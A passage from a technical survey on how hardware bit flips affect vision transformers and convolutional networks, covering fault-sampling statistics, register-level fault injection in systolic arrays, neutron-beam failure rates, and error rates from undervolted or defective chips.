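The objection is strong when failures are rare and severe. If one trial in 20 collapses at some error rate, ten trials would show no collapse 60% of the time, and that error rate would look harmless. Ten trials were enough for the int8 weights at Xidian because the runs hardly differed, but they would be far too few for FP32.

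A sweep can still provide a bound if the researchers repeat it enough times, so the objection concerns the number of repeats more than the sweep itself. Ahmadilivani and colleagues repeated their trials until the average settled. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁸, those trials contained fewer than two flips on average, which is close to a single-flip experiment.

Single-flip sampling cannot show how individually harmless errors add up, and in int8 that accumulation may cause most of the accuracy loss. A margin of error of one percentage point is also too wide for estimating very rare failure rates. By the same formula, measuring a failure rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value at 99% confidence requires about 660,000 flips.

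### Flips in intermediate values

An intermediate value, such as the output of a layer, changes with each input image, so the effect of a flip in it also depends on the image. A sample of flips must therefore cover different images as well as positions and bits.

Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023) had already applied statistical fault sampling to a transformer in *Evaluation and mitigation of faults affecting Swin Transformers*, although Bhaduri and colleagues state that earlier researchers had validated it only on convolutional networks. They sampled faults separately in each part of Swin-Tiny, with a margin of error of one percentage point at 90% confidence. They flipped bits in layer outputs and, in the weights, simulated stuck-at faults, which hold a bit permanently at 0 or 1. Most parts needed nearly 6,800 injections. The last layer needed only 5,584 because its 1,000 outputs contain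 32,000 bits, and the sample-size formula requires fewer injections when the population is that small.

Gavarini and colleagues found that a single fault in a stored weight or an intermediate value can change Swin-Tiny's prediction, as it can in a convolutional network. Their weight results are for stuck-at faults and are not directly comparable with results for flips, because a stuck-at fault does nothing if the bit already has the value at which it sticks. For example, the top exponent bit of a small FP32 weight is 0, so holding it at 0 has no effect, while holding it at 1 has the same effect as flipping it.

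Sampling can require far fewer injections when it takes the stored values into account. For each layer and bit position, *TreeFI* divides the values into ranges in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It then assigns more injections to common ranges where the outcome is hard to predict. For the layer outputs of DeiT-Base, it needs about 27,000 injections, compared with 1.8 million for an earlier statistical method with the same target margin. In a check against exhaustive testing of all 9.4 million possible faults in a small convolutional network, its estimates stayed within the one-point margin.

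The method's last step weights each range's failure rate by how often values fall in that range. On the first layers of DeiT-Tiny, the earlier method gave somewhat different failure rates, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted its results the same way. A similar correction would suit Bhaduri and colleagues' ViT-Tiny experiment, where each tensor's result could be weighted by the number of weights in the tensor.

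### Transformers and convolutional networks at equal rates

Findings conflict on whether transformers withstand bit flips better than convolutional networks. In their 2023 measurements, Xue and colleagues found that vision transformers were generally more resilient than ResNets at the same bit error rate. Bhaduri and colleagues cite Liao and Wang (2025) for the claim that ViT, DeiT and Swin generally lose accuracy faster than convolutional networks at the same rate, but do not mention which bits Liao and Wang exposed to flips or in which number format.

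The networks do similar amounts of arithmetic per weight, so their relative numbers of flips are almost the same whether the flips occur in operations or in weights. The numbers of exposed bits therefore do not support the difference between these two kinds of flips as an explanation. The last column of the table gives the result of the single-flip calculation for each network, assuming that 3% of FP32 weight flips are fatal in all of them.

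| Network | Weights (millions) | Multiply-add pairs per picture (billions) | Pairs per weight | FP32 weight error rate at which half of trials fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 154 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 160 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Swin-T | 29 | 4.5 | 155 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ViT-B | 86 | 17.6 | 205 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The number format and the type of damage may matter more. In the int8 experiments of Xue and colleagues, Swin-T took seven or eight times as many flips per image as ResNet18 before its accuracy began to fall, which more than made up for its extra arithmetic. In FP32 weights, a flip in the top exponent bit is likely to ruin the accuracy of any network, so greater tolerance would help a transformer little. At equal error rates, the network with more weights would then fail first, so Swin-T would do worse than ResNet18 and ViT-B worse than ResNet50, even if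 attention were as robust as convolution. If Liao and Wang flipped FP32 weights, both findings could be correct.

If anything, assuming an equal 3% favors transformers. Bhaduri and colleagues put the usual failure probability of neural networks at between 1% and 3%, based on earlier work with convolutional networks. At 1% per flip, a ResNet would tolerate about three times the rate in the table.

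Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, provide indirect evidence from int8 weights with error correction. They flipped up to 12% of the bits in the protected layers, which held about 40% of each ImageNet model's weights. At 12%, ResNet50 and Swin-T kept at least 96% of their fault-free accuracy. The plain vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 91%, even though the scheme corrected the top five bits of its protected weights and only the top four in the other two networks. Error correction removed most of the large errors, so these results mainly reflect how well the models tolerated the remaining small errors and the occasional failed correction.

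Rahaman and colleagues report results for unprotected int8 weights only for ResNet50, which stays near its fault-free accuracy up to a flip rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly 40 flips. The Xidian group tested unprotected int8 transformers but no convolutional network. A direct comparison would use the same format and the same number of flips for both kinds of network, so that size alone could not explain a difference in accuracy.

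## Software flips compared with flips in a simulated circuit

Software fault injection can change only numbers that a program can reach, but a particle striking a chip can flip a bit in a circuit register, which holds one number between two ticks of the chip's clock. That flip may disappear before it affects any number in the program, or it may corrupt several. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by testing the same int8 networks, including two vision transformers, with software flips and with flips in a simulated circuit.

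### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

The simulated circuit is a systolic array from Gemmini, an open-source generator of AI chips (Genc, Kim and colleagues, 2019). The array is a grid of processing elements, each of which can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total on every clock cycle.

In a matrix product C = A × B, each output is the sum of the products of one row of A with one column of B. Tonetto and colleagues used the output-stationary arrangement, in which each element builds up one output and keeps its total in place. The rows of A enter from the left and the columns of B from the top. Each element multiplies the two numbers that meet in it, then passes one to the right and the other downwards. Every row and column enters one tick after its neighbour, so that the right pairs meet. For two matrices of 2 by 2 numbers, the four elements do the following:

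| Tick | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁₁ × b₁₁ | – | – | – |
| 2 | a₁₂ × b₂₁ | a₁₁ × b₁₂ | a₂₁ × b₁₁ | – |
| 3 | – | a₁₂ × b₂₂ | a₂₂ × b₂₁ | a₂₁ × b₁₂ |
| 4 | – | – | – | a₂₂ × b₂₂ |

The totals then move down and out of the array. The top-left element uses a₁₁ on the first tick, and the top-right element uses it on the second. A flip in a₁₁ as it arrives in the top-left element therefore corrupts two outputs, while a flip as it arrives in the top-right element corrupts only one.

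The matrices in a neural network are much larger than the array, so the software cuts the work into tiles. One attention head in DeiT-S produces a table of about 197 by 197 scores, which takes 625 tiles on an array of 8 by 8 elements.

### One injection, from PyTorch to the array and back

A register-accurate simulation is slow because it computes the contents of every register on every clock cycle. Simulating the first layer of ResNet50 on a complete Gemmini chip with an 8 by 8 array took 1 hour and 16 minutes. Tonetto and colleagues used the fact that a single flip in the array can affect only the tile being processed to avoid most of this work.

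The tool runs the network in PyTorch until it reaches the chosen layer. It then cuts one tile from each of the two matrices and passes them to a simulated array. During the multiplication, the tool flips one bit in one register of one of the array's elements. It puts the tile's results back into the layer's output, and PyTorch computes the rest of the network. The test campaigns took 6% longer on average than campaigns with flips in software alone.

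The tool relies on the order in which the simulator updates registers. Many registers in the array copy their number from a neighbour, and the simulator updates the receiving register before the sending one. The tool flips a bit in the sender just before the update. The receiver copies the wrong number, and the sender then takes its own correct new value, as if a particle had struck the receiver. To check this, the researchers repeated random multiplications with HDFIT, an older tool that adds fault-injection code to every assignment in the circuit description, and the two tools gave identical outputs for the same faults.

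### Results for ten networks

The researchers tested eight convolutional networks and two small vision transformers, DeiT-T (called DeiT-Tiny above) and DeiT-S, on 640 ImageNet pictures. They injected 500 faults per layer per input at each level, one per run, for a total of nearly 42 million. They counted a fault as critical if it made the top label differ from the fault-free network's. This differs slightly from a loss of accuracy, because replacing one wrong label with another also counts.

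The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is the share of faults in the simulated array that are critical. For comparison, the researchers flipped bits in the network's tensors in PyTorch. The program vulnerability factor (PVF) is the share of those flips that are critical.

| Network | Software flips (PVF) | Flips in the array (AVF) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
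| DeiT-S | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| ShuffleNet | 2.11% | 0.60% | 3.5 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.76% | 0.29% | 2.6 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |

Software injection overstated the risk for every network compared with the simulated array, by a factor of about 11 for the transformers and 3 for ResNet50. If faults act independently, half of DeiT-T's predictions would change after about seven faults based on the software figure, or about 76 based on the array figure.

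The ranking of the networks by fragility also changes. In software, both transformers look far more fragile than any of the convolutional networks. In the simulated array, MobileNetV2 is the most fragile, and DeiT-T's disadvantage against ResNet18 shrinks from nearly sixfold to 1.4-fold. MobileNetV2 is more fragile than DeiT-T by only 0.09 points, a difference that could depend on which 640 images the researchers sampled. The narrowing of the gap between the transformers and the ResNets is harder to attribute to chance.

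Such reversals also occur on ordinary processors. In *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos compared a sorting program with a program that computes checksums. Injecting faults in software made the sorting program look almost half as vulnerable as the checksum program, but injecting them into a simulated processor showed it to be almost twice as vulnerable. They also tested a protection method that appeared to cut vulnerability by up to 3.8 times when faults were injected above the hardware level. In the full simulation, the protected programs were up to 30% more vulnerable than the originals.

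### Limits of the transformer figures

The transformer results cover only part of each network. The researchers injected faults into matrix multiplications in the attention blocks and into the final classifier. They do not mention the feed-forward matrices, which account for nearly two thirds of the arithmetic in a vision transformer and had the highest vulnerability factor in the 2023 measurements.

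Every layer also received the same number of faults, although in a real chip a layer that occupies the array for longer is more likely to be hit. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, calculated these odds for two small networks and found that values in the last layer were about a hundred times less likely to be hit than values in earlier layers. In a transformer, giving each layer the same number of faults gives the classifier far too much weight. The classifier does less than 0.01% of the arithmetic in ViT-B/16, but here it would receive one fault in 13 if the researchers tested one multiplication per block, or one in 49 if they tested four. Even if every software flip in the classifier changed the label, those flips could contribute only two to eight percentage points to the DeiT figures, so they may explain part of the 9.95% but not all of it.

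The number of faults also suggests that the researchers tested only some of the layers. At 500 faults per layer for each of 640 pictures, 42 million faults are enough for about 130 layers, but the ten networks have several hundred.

### Why fewer faults in the array do harm

A software flip in a stored number corrupts every calculation that uses it. The tables in *ENFOR-SA*, rafaabt's GitHub repository for the tool, label the software baseline as "naive" random flips in PyTorch, and a column heading in the results suggests that the flips hit the layers' inputs. Each entry of Q in DeiT-S contributes to 197 attention scores, so a flip in the stored entry can spoil all of them. In the array, a flip affects only the copy passing through, which reaches at most eight elements before it leaves. When a later tile needs the same entry, the chip loads a correct copy from memory.

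Software flips in finished outputs understate how far an error can spread, because each corrupts one number, whereas a single register flip can corrupt up to eight. Software injection can therefore exaggerate or understate the spread, depending on which numbers it corrupts.

Zeros in the data hide some register faults. If a flip changes a weight from 5 to 69, the error in each product is 64 times the activation, so an activation of 0 produces no error. Weights in this array travel from left to right, so a weight corrupted in the first column can be multiplied by eight activations, while one corrupted in the last column is multiplied by only one. If half of the activations are zero, a fault has no effect 1 time in 256 in the first column and half of the time in the last. In ResNet50, the researchers found that weight faults in the first columns were the most likely to corrupt the layer's output.

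Zeros can't explain why the gap is so much wider for the transformers, however, because convolutional networks usually have more zeros, due to ReLU, and should benefit more from them. The wide reach of a corrupted input doesn't fully explain it either, because one input of a convolution layer can also feed hundreds of outputs. Tonetto and colleagues do not explain the difference. The large figures for software flips in DeiT-T and DeiT-S may depend partly on details of the baseline, such as the choice of layers.

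Converting the totals back to int8 removes more errors. In one example from the repository, a flip in bit 27 of a register, which would normally change a total by about 134 million, had no effect after the software clamped the result to its permitted range. This can happen when the correct total is negative and the range starts at zero. In a negative total of ordinary size, bit 27 is 1, so the flip makes the total more negative and the clamped result is still zero.

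The effect of a flip also depends on the kind of register it hits. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an int8 array in which the weights stay in place and the totals move. They flipped bits in its registers while it ran three small image classifiers. Faults in the 8-bit registers for weights and activations rarely changed a prediction. Faults in the 32-bit registers that collect the final totals changed the prediction in up to about 25% of trials on a small network for reading digits and up to 30% on a network for colour pictures. These registers have more high-order bits, and they hold each total while the array works through many partial results.

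### Faults in control signals

Some registers in the array hold instructions instead of data, and software injection cannot reach them. Each Gemmini element has a "valid" bit that marks newly arrived numbers as ready to use. If a fault turns this bit off for one clock cycle, the element skips one multiplication and addition, so its output is missing one product.

The "propagate" bit makes an element replace its total with the total from the element above. It must be on when the array loads starting values or moves out results, and off during the calculation. If a fault turns it on during the calculation, the element loses its own total and continues with its neighbour's. The wrong signal then travels down the column and has the same effect on every element below. A fault in the top row can therefore spoil all eight outputs of a column, and in ResNet50 the upper rows were the most critical.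 Flipping a single bit in a software table cannot reproduce this error, because the fault moves a column of totals down by one place.

The simulated array contains only these local control signals, not the circuits that fetch data, issue addresses and start each step. Genc and colleagues found that a 16 by 16 array took up 11.3% of the area of a complete Gemmini system, while on-chip memory took up 67.1%. Error-correcting codes usually protect memory, but faults in the remaining circuits can do more harm than faults in the array. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) injected over two million faults per network into a register-level simulation of a commercial chip in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*. Faults in the units that direct data flow and decode the weights generally led to wrong predictions more often than faults elsewhere.

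Software tools can underestimate or overestimate the harm from hardware faults, depending on which faults and outcomes are counted. In *Thales*, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues concluded that the usual software tools underestimate the accuracy lost to a hardware fault. Their estimate includes the chip's global control registers, where a fault usually crashes the accelerator and leaves no prediction. Tonetto and colleagues found that software overestimates the harm, but they simulated only the array and counted only changed labels, so the two results are compatible.

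Crashes are probably a minority of the visible failures. In *Not All Faults Are Equal*, Cai, Kiamarzi and colleagues (2026) injected 100,000 faults into a simulated cluster of vector processors that was multiplying matrices. At least 86% of the faults with any visible effect corrupted data without disturbing system control, and the share was at least 91% for flips in stored bits. A crash is also easier to notice than a wrong number, so a system can often recover from one by repeating the calculation.

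### What carries over to flips in single operations

Tonetto and colleagues did not use operation-level injection as their software baseline, so their elevenfold gap does not apply directly to the accuracy curves of Xue and colleagues. Flips in single operations match some faults in the array closely and miss others:

| Register with the flipped bit | Effect in the array | Closest flip in a single operation |
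|---|---|---|
| Running total | One total wrong by a power of two | A flip in the result of an addition, with the same effect |
| Weight or activation | Up to eight outputs wrong, each by a different amount | A flip in one product, which spoils only one output |
| Valid bit | One product missing from a total | None |
| Propagate bit | Up to eight totals replaced | None |

The first row covers most of the bits. In the array of Jonckers and colleagues, each element stores 50 bits, of which 32 (64%) hold the running total, 16 (32%) hold an 8-bit weight and an 8-bit activation, and 2 (4%) are control bits. If every bit is equally likely to flip, operation-level injection can reproduce about two thirds of the faults in the array. It probably reproduces a larger share of the harmful ones, because Jonckers and colleagues saw much more damage from flips in totals. Both estimates assume that the chip's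 totals are as wide as the tool's, whose width is not known.

A flip in one operation corrupts one output of a matrix multiplication, rather than every output that depends on a stored number. Operation-level injection therefore avoids what is probably a major source of exaggeration in the software baseline. However, it understates how many outputs go wrong when the fault is in a weight or activation register.

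The objection about zeros is partly right. When an activation is zero, a corrupted weight has no effect, but the operation-level tool can still flip a bit in the product and turn a 0 into 64. These flips correspond to a different physical fault, a brief glitch in the multiplier that is then stored in the running total, which ENFOR-SA leaves out. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues found that ignoring faults of this kind made every unit of the Arm chip look more reliable than it was, so an injector that covers only registers can understate the risk.

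The objection about control signals applies fully, because operation-level injection cannot reproduce a skipped step or a misplaced total. When Xue and colleagues checked their tool against Saca-FI, they removed faults that crash the control logic, so the check could not reveal this omission.

Idle hardware affects the error rate more than it affects the shape of the curve. An element in an 8 by 8 array may multiply during only eight of the roughly 30 clock cycles needed to process a tile with eight products per output. A flip in its weight register during the other cycles usually has no effect. Operation-level injection counts only bits that take part in a calculation, so its rate of 10⁻⁹ is not equivalent to a rate of 10⁻⁹ in the chip's registers. Converting between the two requires the array's schedule and the physical fault rates that researchers measure in neutron beams.

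The two methods also give different results when transformers are compared with convolutional networks. With 16-bit results, the 2023 curves imply that roughly one flip in 2,500 spoils a prediction in Swin-T, against one in 340 in ResNet18. In the simulated array, one fault in 110 changes the label in DeiT-T, against one in 156 in ResNet18. The transformer is therefore about seven times more tolerant per flip than ResNet18 in the 2023 study, but slightly less tolerant in the simulated array. The studies tested different transformers and different layers, and the 2023 figures come from runs with many flips at once. Injecting single flips into the additions and multiplications of DeiT-S, then into the array running the same layers, would separate the effect of the method from these other differences. Including the feed-forward matrices would also show whether they remain the most fragile part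 when the flips occur in registers.

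## Physical error rates from neutron beams and reduced supply voltage

Researchers who flip bits in software choose the error rate themselves. The 2023 sweep by Xue and colleagues covers the range of error rates in which accuracy collapses, but real chips may not make errors that often. To measure how often they do, engineers put a working chip in a particle beam and count its wrong outputs.

### How a beam measures a failure rate

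At sea level, about 13 energetic neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour, so an experimenter relying on them could wait many years for one error. ChipIR, a test facility at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England, produces neutrons with a similar range of energies at about 3.5 million per square centimetre per second. Coelho and colleagues calculate that one minute in that beam equals 1,844 years of natural exposure.

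The chip runs the same program over and over, and the experimenters compare each output with the correct one. Dividing the wrong outputs by the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre (the fluence) gives a cross-section:

cross-section = wrong outputs / fluence

The result is an area. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) describes it as the area of circuit that produces an output error if a particle hits it. Multiplying it by the natural flux gives failures per hour. FIT counts failures per billion hours, so:

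FIT = cross-section × 13 × 10⁹

hours between failures = 10⁹ / FIT

For example, 27 wrong outputs after 3.33 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre give a cross-section of 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². That is about 10.5 FIT, or one failure in nearly 11,000 years. FIT values add up across devices. *Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques* (2022) discusses the Titan supercomputer, which had 18,688 GPUs. If each GPU had a rate of 10.5 FIT, a machine of that size would fail about once every seven months.

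A neutron beam can also be too strong. Two corruptions during one run of a program are very unlikely on the ground, so the experiment should avoid them too. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) therefore kept its error rate below one per 1,000 runs.

Published FIT figures differ in which failures they include. Tyagi and colleagues include both crashes and wrong predictions in theirs, while other groups report separate figures for crashes, for any change in the output and for a changed label. FIT also doesn't account for how long the program takes. If two networks have the same FIT but one takes twice as long per picture, the slower one makes twice as many errors per picture.

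### Vision transformers on NVIDIA GPUs

In *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models*, Roquet and colleagues (2024) studied 12 vision transformers on two NVIDIA GPU architectures. Simulating a GPU's internal circuits could take years to yield enough data for models of this size, so they combined more than 70 hours of neutron beam testing with more than 600 hours of software fault simulation. They used both sets of data to characterise faults in the routines that make up a vision transformer and to identify the faults most likely to reach the output.

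At ChipIR's flux, 70 hours of beam time equal almost 8 million years of exposure at sea level. If all 12 models ran on both architectures, each combination got only about three hours, enough to see a handful of changed labels at the rates measured since. That is hardly enough to rank the models, so most of the detail had to come from the simulation.

*Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues, 2026) describes later GPU tests that Roquet also contributed to. The researchers ran ViT-B and Swin-B, a larger relative of Swin-T, on three NVIDIA RTX A2000 GPUs in the ChipIR beam. They left the GPUs' error-correcting codes on and aimed the beam only at the GPU core, so the separate memory chips received little radiation.

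The team tested how much the choice of test pictures affects the result. Experimenters usually pick a few of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures at random, because one hour of beam time for each would take 5.7 years. The team measured a network's confidence in each picture as the gap between its two highest class probabilities. They then tested four batches of 32 pictures on each network: two random batches, the 32 correctly classified pictures with the highest confidence, and the 32 with the lowest. For one low-confidence picture, ViT-B gave similar probabilities to an old car, an ambulance and a fire engine.

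The table converts their cross-sections to FIT at sea level. The last column is each cross-section times the average fluence per batch, an estimate of how many changed labels the researchers saw.

| Pictures | Network | Cross-section for a changed label (cm²) | FIT | Changed labels seen per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ViT-B | 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7 | about 2 |
| Random | Swin-B | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 | about 5 |
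| Highest confidence | ViT-B | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 | about 5 |
| Highest confidence | Swin-B | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 | about 6 |
| Lowest confidence | Average of both | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10.7 | about 27 |

Only the last row clearly differs from the others. Each of the others depends on only two to six events, too few to show that confident pictures are more fragile than random ones or that Swin-B is more fragile than ViT-B. The paper's most striking result, that low-confidence pictures had 22 times as many changed labels as one random ViT-B batch, probably depends on a single event in that batch.

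Ahmadilivani and colleagues conclude that testing on random pictures can severely underestimate a network's vulnerability. That is true for hard pictures, but a random sample is the right one for ImageNet as a whole, because both networks are confident about most of its pictures. The sample's only fault is its small size, 32 pictures. The low-confidence batch is better read as a worst case, because it contains fewer than one in a thousand of the validation pictures and the network was close to guessing on them even before irradiation.

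The researchers then repeated the comparison in software on every picture the networks classified correctly. They multiplied a whole row or block of a layer's output by an error factor instead of flipping single bits, because a hardware fault often corrupts several neighbouring values. They applied 100 of these faults in the first, middle and last blocks of each network. Testing one fault on all the pictures took about two hours, and the whole campaign took more than 1,200 hours.

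On average, a fault changed the label for 4.47% of pictures in ViT-B and 2.70% in Swin-B. About half the labels changed in both networks for the pictures classified with the least confidence, but at a confidence near 0.9 only 1.53% changed in ViT-B and 0.60% in Swin-B. The researchers say that Swin-B was also more robust under the beam, but their cross-sections for random and high-confidence pictures suggest the opposite, though these are based on very few events.

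The software simulation exaggerated the effect of prediction confidence on failure rates. Low-confidence pictures failed about 34 times as often as high-confidence ones in the simulation, but only about five times as often in the beam. The counts are small, but still large enough to show a gap of this size. A likely explanation is that some neutron faults produce errors large enough to overturn even a confident prediction, which the error factors chosen for the simulation rarely did.

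### Vision transformers on Google's Coral Edge TPU

The Coral Edge TPU is a 2-watt chip with a systolic array for 8-bit arithmetic. Unlike the memory in the RTX A2000, its input buffers have no error protection. Coelho and colleagues irradiated four of these chips while Raspberry Pi computers outside the beam checked the outputs. They tested 18 programs over 266 hours, including six small vision transformers that classified pictures from CIFAR-100. At the paper's rate of 1,844 years of natural exposure per minute, this equals about 29 million years, or 258 billion hours, though the paper reports it as 258 billion years.

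The chips rarely crashed, partly because the driver software runs on the Raspberry Pi. Wrong outputs were more common, but most changed only the class probabilities and not the top label. When the label changed, the correct class was still among the top five.

The paper presents absolute FIT values only in charts, but a rough estimate is possible from the text. The researchers recorded at least 100 events for each of four test programs that ran single attention heads or transformer blocks. If the 18 programs shared the beam time equally, 100 events correspond to about 7 FIT, mostly from events that did not change the label. This is the same order of magnitude as the GPU results.

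Their clearest results are ratios between models:

| Comparison | Ratio of FIT rates |
|---|---|
| One attention head of size 256 against one of size 128 | about 1 |
| Transformer block with 16 heads of size 256 against 8 heads of size 128 | 2.51 |
| Whole network with 16 heads (ViT-16) against 8 heads (ViT-8) | 5.31 |
| ViT-8 against a version that prepares its patches with convolutions | 1.71 |

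Coelho and colleagues conclude that the error rate rises with the number of heads but not with the size of each head. Results from three EfficientFormers, a family of transformers designed for fast hardware, are consistent with the finding on head size. All three have eight heads and similar FIT rates, although the larger two are about 2.5 times the size of the smallest. The results fit the finding on the number of heads poorly, because the EfficientFormers fail about as often as ViT-16 despite having half as many heads. The researchers attribute this to other parts of the EfficientFormer design. ViT-16 and ViT-8 also differ in patch size, so the factor of 5.31 is not due to the number of heads alone.

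The same chip, kept constantly busy, fails more often when it runs a larger model, probably partly because its buffers are unprotected. A flip in an empty part of a buffer does nothing, and a larger model fills more of the buffer with numbers it still needs. A larger model also takes longer per image, so its errors per image rise by more than its FIT rate does.

The researchers ran four parts of the network separately in the beam, saved the corrupted outputs, and inserted them into a full, fault-free network to see which errors changed the predicted label. Errors in the patch embedding changed the label in about 15% of cases in ViT-8 and 20% in ViT-16. Transformer layers produced the most errors, but few of these changed the label. The researchers point out that the patch embedding is the only part without a residual connection, so no correct copy of the data dilutes the error.

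These rates are for a chip that runs one part of the network continuously. In a complete network, the patch embedding takes a small share of the running time, so only a small share of the neutrons hit the chip while it runs. It therefore contributes much less to the network's failures than the 15% to 20% figure suggests.

### What a particle strike does to a tensor

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed TPUs to beams of neutrons, protons and heavy ions for the equivalent of 104 million years on Earth. The faults corrupted rectangular regions of a layer's output rather than single values, which agrees with the circuit simulations described earlier. The team then built a software injector that reproduces these rectangles. Its predicted FIT rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. Across six million injections, fully connected and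 convolutional layers were more vulnerable than other layers, and how errors spread depended on the input image, especially in networks with attention.

A factor of 1.7 is close for this kind of estimate, which suggests that software injection can be realistic when the error pattern comes from a beam experiment. *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines neutron and proton beams with circuit simulation and software injection to trace wrong predictions back to the hardware faults that caused them.

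Protons and heavy ions matter mainly in space. Loureiro Coelho, Fernandes Dos Santos and colleagues (2025) exposed NVIDIA's TX2, a small embedded computer, to both while it ran two vision transformers and ResNet-50, and reported the results in *Impact of Radiation-Induced Effects on Embedded GPUs Executing Large Machine Learning Models*. In the heavy-ion tests, at temperatures up to 80 °C, they saw no latch-up, a radiation-triggered short circuit that can destroy a chip. Soft errors still changed outputs and interrupted the programs.

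### From FIT to a bit error rate

Beam results count failures per hour, and injection sweeps count flips per bit. Converting one into the other requires the time per picture and the number of exposed bits:

faults per picture = FIT × 10⁻⁹ × hours per picture

bit error rate = faults per picture / exposed bits per picture

The FIT in this formula must count all faults that corrupt data, not only those that change a label. In the GPU tests, faults changed ViT-B's labels on random pictures at 0.7 FIT, and about 4.5% of the simulated errors changed a label. This suggests that errors large enough to spoil a row or block of values occurred at roughly 15 FIT. Counting smaller faults that vanish inside the chip would raise the figure.

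If a chip has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, which is a generous assumption, and needs 10 milliseconds per picture, it has 2.8 × 10⁻¹² faults per picture. ViT-B/16 exposes 845 billion bits per picture by the earlier count, so the bit error rate is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Other bit widths would change this rate by a factor of about three. The lowest rate in the 2023 sweep, 10⁻¹¹, is three trillion times higher and already causes about eight flips per picture. A neutron flux a thousand times higher, more than an airliner meets at cruising altitude, would still leave the chip's bit error rate nine orders of magnitude below the sweep's lowest rate.

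Even in the beam, this chip would take a fault in only about one picture in 370. Under natural radiation, a picture with two independent faults practically never occurs. Whether errors accumulate, which decides how steeply accuracy collapses in a sweep, therefore makes no difference to radiation on the ground. The rate of wrong predictions is a simple product:

changed labels per billion hours = faults per billion hours × chance that a single fault changes the label

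The two-level GPU studies use the same reasoning. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) measured in a neutron beam how often each type of instruction on an NVIDIA K40 GPU gives a wrong result. The error bars are wide because the test used one GPU for fifteen hours, and the paper reports only relative rates, not absolute FIT values. Readers can therefore compare two programs on the chip but cannot convert its fault rate into a bit error rate.

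### Chips that run below their rated voltage

Error rates like those in the sweeps occur when engineers lower the supply voltage to save energy. The energy used to switch a circuit varies roughly with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.8 volts saves about a fifth of that energy.

Xue and colleagues used this trade-off in their 2022 Winograd paper. They modelled a published 28-nanometre accelerator that runs at 667 MHz and can lower its voltage from 0.9 to 0.7 volts. For each voltage, they took the chip's bit error rate and looked up the accuracy of an int16 VGG19 at that rate. The important changes occurred between 0.77 and 0.82 volts. VGG19 loses 30 points of accuracy at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the researchers allowed losses of 1% to 10%, so their usable voltages presumably correspond to somewhat lower error rates. Those rates are still around a hundred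 trillion times the rate calculated above for radiation.

A network that tolerates more errors can run at a lower voltage. With Winograd convolution and a voltage chosen for it, the accelerator used 42.89% less energy than with standard convolution at its best voltage. Most of that saving comes from doing fewer multiplications. Choosing the voltage based on the error tolerance of the Winograd version rather than the standard version contributed 7.19%.

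The error rate depends on the manufacturing process, circuit design and clock as well as the voltage. This accelerator starts to make errors near 0.8 volts at 667 MHz, but the array that Maras and colleagues simulated was still free of errors at 0.7 volts and 2.1 GHz. A curve of accuracy against voltage therefore applies to only one chip, but one plotted against bit error rate is easier to reuse for other chips if their bits flip in a similar pattern.

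That condition is the calculation's weak point because the 2022 experiment flipped bits at random positions, while real low-voltage errors concentrate in the top bits. A real chip would therefore probably lose accuracy at a higher voltage than the calculation predicts.

The language-model experiments of Xie and colleagues are more relevant to transformers because they flipped high bits. The two matrices most sensitive to large errors were the one that joins the attention heads and the second in the feed-forward block. Multiplying by these two matrices accounts for about 40% of the arithmetic in ViT-B/16. If vision transformers behave the same way, an engineer could lower the voltage further during the other 60% than during these two steps, as long as the chip can change its voltage quickly enough.

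### Defective processors

A marginal chip running at its normal voltage can reach the error rates in the sweeps. Meta estimates that a cluster of 10,000 GPUs contains around ten faulty ones.

How many wrong results a faulty chip produces per picture depends on how often the defect shows and how much of the work passes through the faulty circuit. Suppose that the circuit handles one in 10,000 of ViT-B/16's operations. The mildest and the worst defects that Zheng and colleagues found would then give:

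| Defect | Share of all results that are wrong | Wrong results per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest (one failure in 10⁸) | 10⁻¹² | 0.035, or one in every 28 pictures |
| Worst (fails every time) | 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 million |

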